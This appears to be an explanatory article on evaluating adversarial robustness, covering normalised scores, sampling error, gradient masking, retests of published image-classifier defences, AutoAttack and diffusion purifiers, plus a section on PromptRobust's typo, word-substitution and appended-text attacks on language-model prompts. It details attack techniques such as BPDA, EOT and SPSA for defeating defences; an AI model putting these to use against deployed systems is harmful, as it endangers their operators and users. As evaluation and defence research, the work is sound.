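The gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus a reference accuracy, so a negative gap means that the defended model is worse on unaltered images. Some of the references come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. They include the best undefended model, the median one, and the best one published by the end of the defended model's year. Another reference is an undefended network with the same architecture. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

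| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best | Best by that year | Median | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
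| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Matching by year barely changes the gap, because undefended models were already close to their best when most of the defended ones appeared. On CIFAR-10, undefended models had reached 99.37% accuracy by 2019. Matching by architecture removes about a third of the gap in the first row and about half on ImageNet, which suggests that much of the gap to the best model comes from network design, training data and other differences besides the defence.

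Many networks have no published undefended accuracy, so 94 of the 184 architecture matches use a related architecture as a proxy. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, for example, is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another small network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0%, so the proxy probably understates how much accuracy the large network loses when defended.

On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way and make the gap look too large. The most robust model is also a WideResNet-70-16, with 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure. WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. The exact matches are safer to use for CIFAR-100, although there are only 10 of them.

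In every track, the best model "without extra data" has the same accuracy as the best model overall, and Bunzel warns that the site's label for extra data may be unreliable. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy among the CIFAR-10 models, but the ten most robust of them average 93.65%.

### One model, several drops

The most robust model in the first track, a WideResNet-94-16 with a defence called MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under attack is 18.3 points below its own clean accuracy and 24.2 points below the 99.50% clean accuracy of the best undefended model. The two drops differ by 5.9 points, which is the gap in clean accuracy between the two models. The next table gives both drops for the most robust model in each track.

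| Track | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop from own clean accuracy | Drop from best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.60% | 75.28% | 18.3 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 | 28.9 |

The ImageNet model loses less than the first CIFAR-10 model by one baseline and more by the other. (The ImageNet budget is also half as large, so neither comparison is fair to begin with.)

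Within one track, subtracting each model's accuracy under attack from a fixed 99.50% ranks the models exactly as accuracy under attack does. The difference shows how far a defended model under attack falls below the best clean accuracy achieved without a defence. It doesn't measure the harm done by the defence, because the best undefended model would probably lose nearly all its accuracy under the same attack. An ordinary network in ARBiBench kept 7.87% of its clean accuracy at almost the same budget. To judge the benefit of a defence, a tester has to attack both the defended and the undefended model. Bunzel reports the gap in clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack separately and argues against merging them.

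### Why a costly defence can report a smaller drop

A defence can reduce the drop in performance by making a classifier mislabel vulnerable inputs even when they are clean, as with the modified model C. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) show this effect in real networks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes, using ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. They score each network against ℓ2 attacks by dividing its average accuracy at six attack sizes by a constant that is the same for every network.

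| Attack size in training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 17.2 |
| 600 | 84.7% | 71.6 |
| 1,200 | 82.3% | 82.0 |
| 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 |
| 4,800 | 68.3% | 87.7 |

Going from 2,400 to 4,800 lowers the network's clean accuracy by 8.5 points and, because the constant is below 1, lowers its accuracy under ℓ2 attack by less than 0.8 points. The average drop from the network's own clean accuracy therefore shrinks by at least 7.7 points, and the accuracy ratio rises by about 11%. Someone who used either score to choose between the two networks would pick the one that is less accurate both on clean images and under ℓ2 attack.

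Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that finds the trade-off inherent, and later work by Pang and colleagues that argues for reconciling robustness and accuracy. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to unexpected attacks, stronger regularisation also improves robustness to such attacks but lowers clean accuracy. Some methods improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered images, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1% and its average score over six other attacks, as measured by Kang and colleagues, from 13.2 to 23.2. ℓ2 adversarial training raised that score much further, to 50.7.

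A model's own clean accuracy is still a reasonable baseline when the models solve different tasks and have no common reference. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of about 99% and 80%. It divides each network's accuracy at every attack size by its clean accuracy, so both networks' scores start at 1.

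### Scores relative to AlexNet

Other scores use a separate model as the reference. The best-known example comes from natural corruption, where nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are much harder than others, they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older and weaker network. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

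$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The relative version first subtracts each network's clean error, so it compares how much the two networks deteriorate:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

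Under JPEG compression, AlexNet's average error was 60.7% and ResNet-50's was about 47%. The ratio of ResNet-50's error to AlexNet's gives a corruption error of 77%. But ResNet-50's error rose by about 23 percentage points from a clean error of 23.9%, while AlexNet's rose by 17 from 43.5%. The relative corruption error, which is the ratio of these increases, is 132%, so ResNet-50 looks worse than AlexNet on this measure.

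The same reversal appears in the averages over all corruptions. The published errors for each corruption also give the plain accuracies, so readers can compare the two networks in several ways.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 21% | 39% | ResNet-50 |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points | AlexNet |
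| Share of clean accuracy kept | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE | 100% | 76.7% | ResNet-50 |
| Relative mCE | 100% | 105.0% | AlexNet |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the relative scores that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better clean accuracy. That conclusion depends on subtracting clean error from error under corruption. AlexNet had only 56.5 points of accuracy to lose and lost most of them, while ResNet-50 kept a clearly larger share of its clean accuracy. Some later designs improved both mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

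Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" for this, but the choice can still change how classifiers rank, because the baseline sets how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so one point of error counts 1.6 times as much for brightness as for noise. The relative version divides by the increase in AlexNet's error, which was 13 points for brightness and 49 for noise, so a point counts almost four times as much for brightness.

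Suppose network G has 60% error on noise and 30% on brightness, and network H has 70% and 22%. G has the lower average error, 45% against 46%. But if each error is first divided by a reference network's error on the same corruption, 90% for noise and 55% for brightness, the averages are 0.61 for G and 0.59 for H, so H ranks better.

A normalised score also requires everyone to use the same reference numbers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had processed the corrupted images in slightly different ways, so it specifies whose AlexNet errors it used as the reference. It also reports the plain average error, which needs no reference.

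### Scores relative to an adversarially trained model

Kang and colleagues wanted to average results over very different attacks, including artificial snow, fog and elastic warping, but the sizes of these attacks have no common unit. In one set of experiments, they trained classifiers against snow attacks of size 8 and ℓ1 attacks of size 612,000.

Their solution was to measure each attack by how well adversarial training can resist it. For an attack $A$ of size ε, the reference accuracy $\text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon)$ is the best accuracy that they could achieve by training a network against that same attack. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a model is

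$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under attack at each of six sizes. A score of 100 means that the model does as well, in total, as networks trained specifically against the attack. Kang and colleagues chose the six sizes so that the reference accuracies fall in a similar way for every attack. They recommend keeping the same reference architecture, ResNet-50 for the ImageNet classes and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, even when the model under test has a different one.

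For a single attack, UAR's denominator is the same for every model, so UAR ranks models by their average accuracy under attack. The normalisation matters when a tester averages over several attacks, as in mean UAR, which covers six, because it gives more weight to attacks that adversarial training resists poorly. When Kang and colleagues raised the size of the ℓ∞ attack used in training from 4 to 32, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but mean UAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a weakness that ℓ∞ tests alone would have missed.

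A model's UAR depends on how well other people can train the reference models. Suppose the six reference accuracies add up to 330 points and a model's add up to 190, for a UAR of 58. If a better training method raised the reference total to 380, the model's UAR would fall to 50, even though the model had not changed. UAR also doesn't correct for the model's own clean accuracy, so a better architecture can raise the score without any defence. A later version of the paper uses a larger set of attacks and a different headline score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy.

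### Baselines that depend on the prompt

A language model's baseline accuracy depends on how the tester words the instructions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked these instructions in the *PromptRobust* benchmark and left the questions unchanged. One altered set of instructions can therefore cause errors across a whole dataset.

They used seven attacks on 13 datasets, which covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, translation and mathematics. Two attacks add typos, two replace words with similar ones, two append irrelevant text, and one imitates the English of speakers of other languages. The score is the performance drop rate, which is the relative drop in whatever measure suits the task. Zhu and colleagues dropped three of their nine models because they performed too poorly even with clean prompts. The others had these average drop rates:

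| Model | Average drop rate |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 |

Word replacement lowered performance the most, with average drop rates of 0.31 and 0.33 for the two attacks. The paper's introduction gives 39%, which doesn't match its results. Prompts with three worked examples were more robust, with a drop rate of 0.21 compared with about 0.33 for prompts without examples. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

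Some of the comparisons between models are also uneven. To save money, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with prompts designed to fool ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that this may explain its good score. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, Vicuna's baseline accuracy with clean prompts averaged 21%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because many of its replies contained neither answer. Its drop rate of 0.83 on that task may reflect its failure to produce usable replies more than its failure to understand the sentences.

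The baseline can also determine whether an attack appears to work. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, a set of questions that other researchers had already altered to mislead language models. With unaltered prompts, GPT-4 scored 81.5% on ordinary questions and 66.9% on AdvGLUE. Appending random characters to the prompt lowered the AdvGLUE score to 64.6%. That is a relative drop of 21% from the score on ordinary questions, but only 3% from the AdvGLUE score with unaltered prompts, which is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the prompt.

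Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked the three that performed best. Their description of the setup mentions one sample of questions per dataset, taken from the validation or test set, but no separate questions for choosing the prompts. If they used the same questions to choose the prompts and to measure the baseline, the baseline is too high, because the best prompts scored well on those questions partly by luck.

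Suppose all ten prompts have a true accuracy of 80%, and the tester tries each on 200 questions, the number that Zhu and colleagues used for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on several datasets. Chance alone would shift each result by about 2.8 points, and the best three would average about 83% if these errors were independent. Harmlessly rewording those three would bring their average back to about 80%, an apparent drop rate of 3.6%. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the bias is smaller.

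The attack can also bias the result. Finding one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, and a search for the worst prompt will favour prompts that happen to score low on those questions. Neither this bias nor the one from choosing the clean prompt could explain Vicuna's drop rate of 0.69, but together they could make up a noticeable part of a drop rate of 0.08. A tester can avoid both by choosing the clean and adversarial prompts on one set of questions and measuring the drop on another.

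### Sampling error

Even without any selection, a test set is only a sample of the inputs a classifier might meet. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent inputs, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy under attack, the 95% confidence interval is 3.0 points either way on 1,000 inputs and 1.0 point on 10,000. On the smallest PromptRobust dataset, which has 71 questions, it is more than 11 points either way. A weak attack overestimates robust accuracy however many inputs the tester uses.

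When two classifiers are tested on the same inputs, the confidence interval for either accuracy is a poor guide to the uncertainty in their difference. Some inputs are hard for both classifiers, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores. Only the inputs on which the classifiers disagree affect the difference. Suppose one classifier gets 600 of 1,000 attacked inputs right and another gets 570. If we treat the results as independent, the difference is 3.0 ± 4.3 points, which could easily be chance. If instead we know that both classifiers got the same 550 inputs right, only the first got another 50 right, and only the second got another 20 right, the paired interval is 3.0 ± 1.6 points, which excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval less when the classifiers' errors are unrelated.

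Measuring clean and attacked accuracy on the same inputs gives a narrower confidence interval for the drop. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on the same 1,000 inputs, the paired interval for the 30-point drop is ±2.8 points, compared with ±3.6 for two independent samples. When the reference comes from another paper, as in VanillaBench, readers usually have only the two total accuracies and can't pair the inputs. One defended CIFAR-10 model scores 0.40 points higher than a reference model with the same architecture, but the unpaired interval at about 95% accuracy on 10,000 images is ±0.6 points, so the difference could be due to sampling error.

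An accuracy ratio needs its own confidence interval because its denominator is also an estimate. For a worst-case attack, the ratio is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, so the effective sample size is the number of initially correct answers. If 600 of 900 correct answers stay correct, the ratio is 0.67 ± 0.03. If a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 clean inputs right and 100 of those stay correct under attack, its accuracy under attack is 10% ± 1.9 points, but its ratio is 0.50 ± 0.07. On the 71-question dataset, Vicuna's average clean accuracy was 22.6%, or about 16 correct answers, so a ratio of 0.5 would have an interval of roughly ±0.24.

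## Published defences attacked again

A weak attack can distort a robustness score far more than sampling error, which usually moves it by a few percentage points. In 2017, the high-level guided denoiser, a defence that cleans each image with a neural network before passing it to the classifier, won a public competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested it on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Its accuracy was 75% on attack images made for the undefended classifier, which was almost no drop. When they ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy was 0%.

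Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true and measured error under attack its "obscurity" to that attack. In this case the gap was 75 points, so every formula that uses accuracy under attack would have given a wrong score.

The second test was an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also requires the attack to be built after the defence is complete and to be limited only by the threat model.

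### Gradient masking

Many retests succeeded because the original attack had followed a useless gradient. The models in these cases had gradient masking, a property that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

Suppose an image has a single pixel $x$ with a brightness of 0.51, which an attack may change by up to 0.1. The loss is $1 + 20(x - 0.5)$, and the classifier makes an error when the loss exceeds 2, which happens when $x$ is above 0.55. The slope is 20 everywhere, so PGD brightens the pixel and soon finds an error.

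Now add a "defence" that rounds $x$ down to a multiple of 0.02 before classifying it. The loss becomes a staircase. Between 0.50 and 0.52 it is flat, so the gradient at 0.51 is zero and PGD stays where it is. But a brightness of 0.57 rounds down to 0.56, where the loss is 2.2, so the classifier still gets it wrong. The defence has removed the gradient and left the adversarial examples in place. (With one pixel, a random start would find an error about a quarter of the time. With thousands of pixels, luck is rarely enough.)

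An attacker can recover the slope by comparing the losses at two points further apart. At 0.55 and 0.47, which round to 0.54 and 0.46, the losses are 1.8 and 0.2. The difference of 1.6 over a distance of 0.08 gives a slope of 20 again. Uesato and colleagues used a version of this method called SPSA, which changes all the pixels at once in random directions and needs no gradient from the model.

Another remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the loss with the rounding in place, but leaves it out when computing the gradient. This works when the omitted step changes its input only slightly, as rounding and JPEG compression do.

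k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is a defence that keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant to destroy the gradient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted its loss and found a staircase with plateaus so narrow that changing the input by less than 0.1% could move the loss from one to another. They smoothed out the steps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and the attack then worked.

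Gradients can also be unreliable for an attacker when a classifier is randomised, because a change that raises the loss on one run may lower it on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by averaging the gradient over many runs before each step. When a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, the gradient can shrink towards zero or become extremely large by the time it reaches the pixels.

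### Retests from 2016 to 2020

The first well-known case was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. The trained network's raw output scores differed so much from one another that the cross-entropy gradient vanished. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that dividing the scores by a large constant was enough to break the defence. The same change later worked on the CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients.

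*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' own designers had chosen. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
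| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (moves an image towards more probable ones) | 46% | 9% |

In the second row, thermometer encoding made the network less robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training reached about 47% accuracy under attack without the encoding. The encoded network had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

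Uesato and colleagues retested five defences in the same year, two of which are also in the table. The two groups used different attacks on PixelDefend but measured similar scores, 9% and about 10%. They also nearly agreed on random resizing, at 0.0% and about 1%. Scores from weak attacks, however, depend heavily on which attack the tester picks. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% for PixelDefend under the earlier type of attack, while its designers had reported 46% under theirs.

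Adversarial training remained effective in both studies. Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 51% against SPSA and 47% against PGD. For only 0.2% of images, SPSA found an error that PGD had missed. This is decent evidence that the PGD score was close to the network's true robustness, though another kind of attack might still have found more errors.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some sort of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 of these defences and got around every one. The table gives five results on CIFAR-10, all for ℓ∞ budgets.

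| Defence | Budget | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

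The defence in the last row, mixup inference, added almost nothing to the network's score, which was 42.5% without it.

Existing attack techniques were enough to break the diverse ensemble. Its designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 50 steps reduced it to 20%. At 250 steps it was 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack reduced it to zero. Each of these percentages is a correct measure of accuracy under the particular attack used.

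Both Uesato and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues chose which defences to attack, so their results don't show how often published defences fail. Uesato's group looked for defences that they suspected of hiding adversarial examples. Tramèr's group wanted to illustrate a range of ideas, though they reported every defence they had selected. The nine conference papers are a better sample because they were all the accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, but the sample is small.

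### Symptoms that reveal masking

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five results that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Images made for another network reduced the accuracy of the encoded, adversarially trained network above to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget has no limit.
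- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A reader can often spot these symptoms of a bad attack in published results, without knowing how the defence works. The ensemble with error-correcting codes had nearly 40% accuracy on ten classes at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where no classifier can beat guessing. Its designers had cited the same curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell steeply at first. Tramèr and colleagues traced the attack's failure to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable.

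The absence of the five symptoms is weaker evidence than their presence, because some models with masked gradients show none of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the symptoms as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise. *Obfuscated Gradients* had already warned that the list might not cover every case.

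### AutoAttack, part by part

In response to the broken defences, Carlini and colleagues wrote guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and blamed the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each defence. To provide one, they proposed AutoAttack, which combines four fixed attacks.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, twice the perturbation budget, to search widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. Each run has 100 steps, with the first checkpoint after step 22.

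One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to survive rescaling. If $z_y$ is the raw score for the correct class and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three highest scores, then

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

If a classifier gives scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would vanish. DLR becomes positive when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that tries nine wrong classes in turn.

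Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best ordinary PGD attack with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.00%. APGD with the untargeted DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. It looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so AutoAttack has to check whether that change fits the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on colour photographs, but it is useful against a classifier whose output changes in steps, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

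### What AutoAttack changed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured a lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. That model's accuracy differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of PGD. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models and more than 30 points below it for eight.

The next table gives results, in percent, for four of the CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. They are the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one published by Zhang and Xu in 2020, one published by Pang and colleagues the same year, and one with k-WTA.

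| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-WTA | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The four attacks gave roughly similar results on the first network but very different results on the others. On Pang and colleagues' network, APGD with cross-entropy barely reduced accuracy, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. On the k-WTA network, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square reduced accuracy the most. A tester who ran only one attack on either of these networks could have misjudged its accuracy under attack by more than 50 percentage points.

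The retest also reverses a ranking. Zhang and Xu's network was almost 22 points more robust than the one by Mądry and colleagues according to the reported scores, but 7.6 points less robust under AutoAttack. Its absolute drop grew from 21.6 points to 53.8.

No standard correction would have fixed the published scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the scores of 16 changed by less than 6 points, and those of the other nine fell by 11 to 40 points. Readers could not have told for certain from the reported scores alone which networks were in which group.

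### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench excludes the kinds of model on which AutoAttack is least reliable. A classifier must always give the same output for the same input, must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, and must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. The leaderboard can also show a lower "best known" accuracy when another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

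These rules exclude many of the defences that the retests broke. k-WTA has gradients almost everywhere, but they describe only tiny plateaus, so it is arguably a borderline case under the first rule. Random resizing fails the second rule. Defense-GAN, one of the nine defences from 2018, fails the third because it searches for a generated image similar to the input before classifying.

Among the leaderboard entries that VanillaBench compiled in 2026, the WideResNet with MeanSparse has the highest CIFAR-10 score at 8/255, 75.28%. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 retest scored 59.53% at that budget. Both scores were measured with AutoAttack, so the rise of almost 16 points can't be due to weaker attacks in newer papers. Some of it could still come from adaptation to AutoAttack itself, since anyone designing a defence can run the test in advance.

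### Random classifiers and diffusion purifiers

For random classifiers, Croce and Hein changed the procedure. APGD averaged 20 gradients before each step, and Square accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because its results lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness undoes them. Accuracy was again lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. The accuracy of one model, JEM-10, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

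The score of a random classifier also depends on how many runs decide each answer, so that number needs to be reported. Tramèr and colleagues tested a generative classifier that mislabelled unaltered MNIST digits 5% to 10% of the time because its internal estimates varied so much. An attacker who can resubmit an image therefore needs no perturbation. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of error, 50 attempts would produce at least one error 92% of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients* used a much stricter criterion for two random defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten runs. Accuracy still fell to 0% for one defence and to below 10% for the other.

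Many recent defences purify the input with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. The purifier adds some noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps, which is meant to remove the adversarial change as well. Each run is random, and computing the gradient through all the steps often needs more memory than the tester has. Testers therefore approximate the gradient, and a poor approximation makes the purifier look more robust than it is.

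*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a series of attacks on defences that purify an image before classifying it. It describes BPDA as ineffective against these defences when BPDA assumes that the purifier leaves the image unchanged. DiffPGD, a 2023 attack, sent gradients through DDIM, a more tractable purifier, but did not average over the purifier's randomness. The paper's own attack combines ordinary PGD with DDIM and uses EOT to do this averaging.

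Images made by running this attack on DDIM alone also succeeded against eight other purifiers, at an average rate of 80.4% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The attack had no access to those purifiers' gradients or outputs. All the systems had classified the test inputs correctly before the attack, so existing errors did not inflate the figure.

The result is striking because Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. But the eight purifiers include two simple filters and JPEG compression, which may have raised the average. All the systems also shared one downstream classifier, which could have helped the attack. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee success, since images made for weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. Even so, the 80.4% average is better evidence about purifiers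 as a group than about any one of them.

Wang and colleagues' attack casts doubt on the high scores that purifiers get under the random version of AutoAttack. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, cite a score of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure, a diffusion purifier that was one of Wang and colleagues' eight targets. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the attack can break purifiers at half that budget without access to them, which suggests that DiffPure's true robust accuracy may be well below 71.29%.

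Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% in the same kind of test for their new classifier, which they trained without adversarial examples. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random positions. The score is higher than the RobustBench leader's, but they say the two protocols are too different to compare the scores. They also checked for masking with Square Attack, PGD with up to 100 steps, and images made to fool a ResNet-50.

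Those checks are sensible, but the designers were still testing their own defence, and a ResNet-50 may be too different from an oscillator network for adversarial images made against it to transfer. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the network is robust only within a narrow range of settings, but the same pattern could appear if the two-dimensional version merely masked its gradients better. An attack designed for the oscillators would help to settle which explanation is right.

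### A fixed test or an adaptive attack

The main argument for a fixed test is that it makes scores comparable across papers. When every paper chooses its own attack, a high score may reflect a robust model or weak testing, and the case of Zhang and Xu shows how easily the two are confused. AutoAttack tests every model the same way, requires no expertise to run, and takes about as much computing time as researchers were already spending on their evaluations. It would also have caught most of the badly inflated claims in Croce and Hein's sample before publication.

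Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because none of their strategies would have worked on all 13 defences. For example, AutoAttack left one k-WTA network with 18.50% accuracy, and the attack designed for k-WTA left an adversarially trained one with 0.16%, though these may not have been the same trained network. AutoAttack correctly showed that the original claim was too high, but someone who stopped there would have credited the defence with robustness it probably didn't have.

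A fixed test can also be designed for the wrong goal. One of the 13 defences rejects inputs whose scores change suspiciously when it adds noise, and its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. AutoAttack is designed only to cause a wrong label, so its images might well set off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each altered image produce the same raw scores as an ordinary image from another class. The classifier mislabelled every altered image, and the detector caught none of them.

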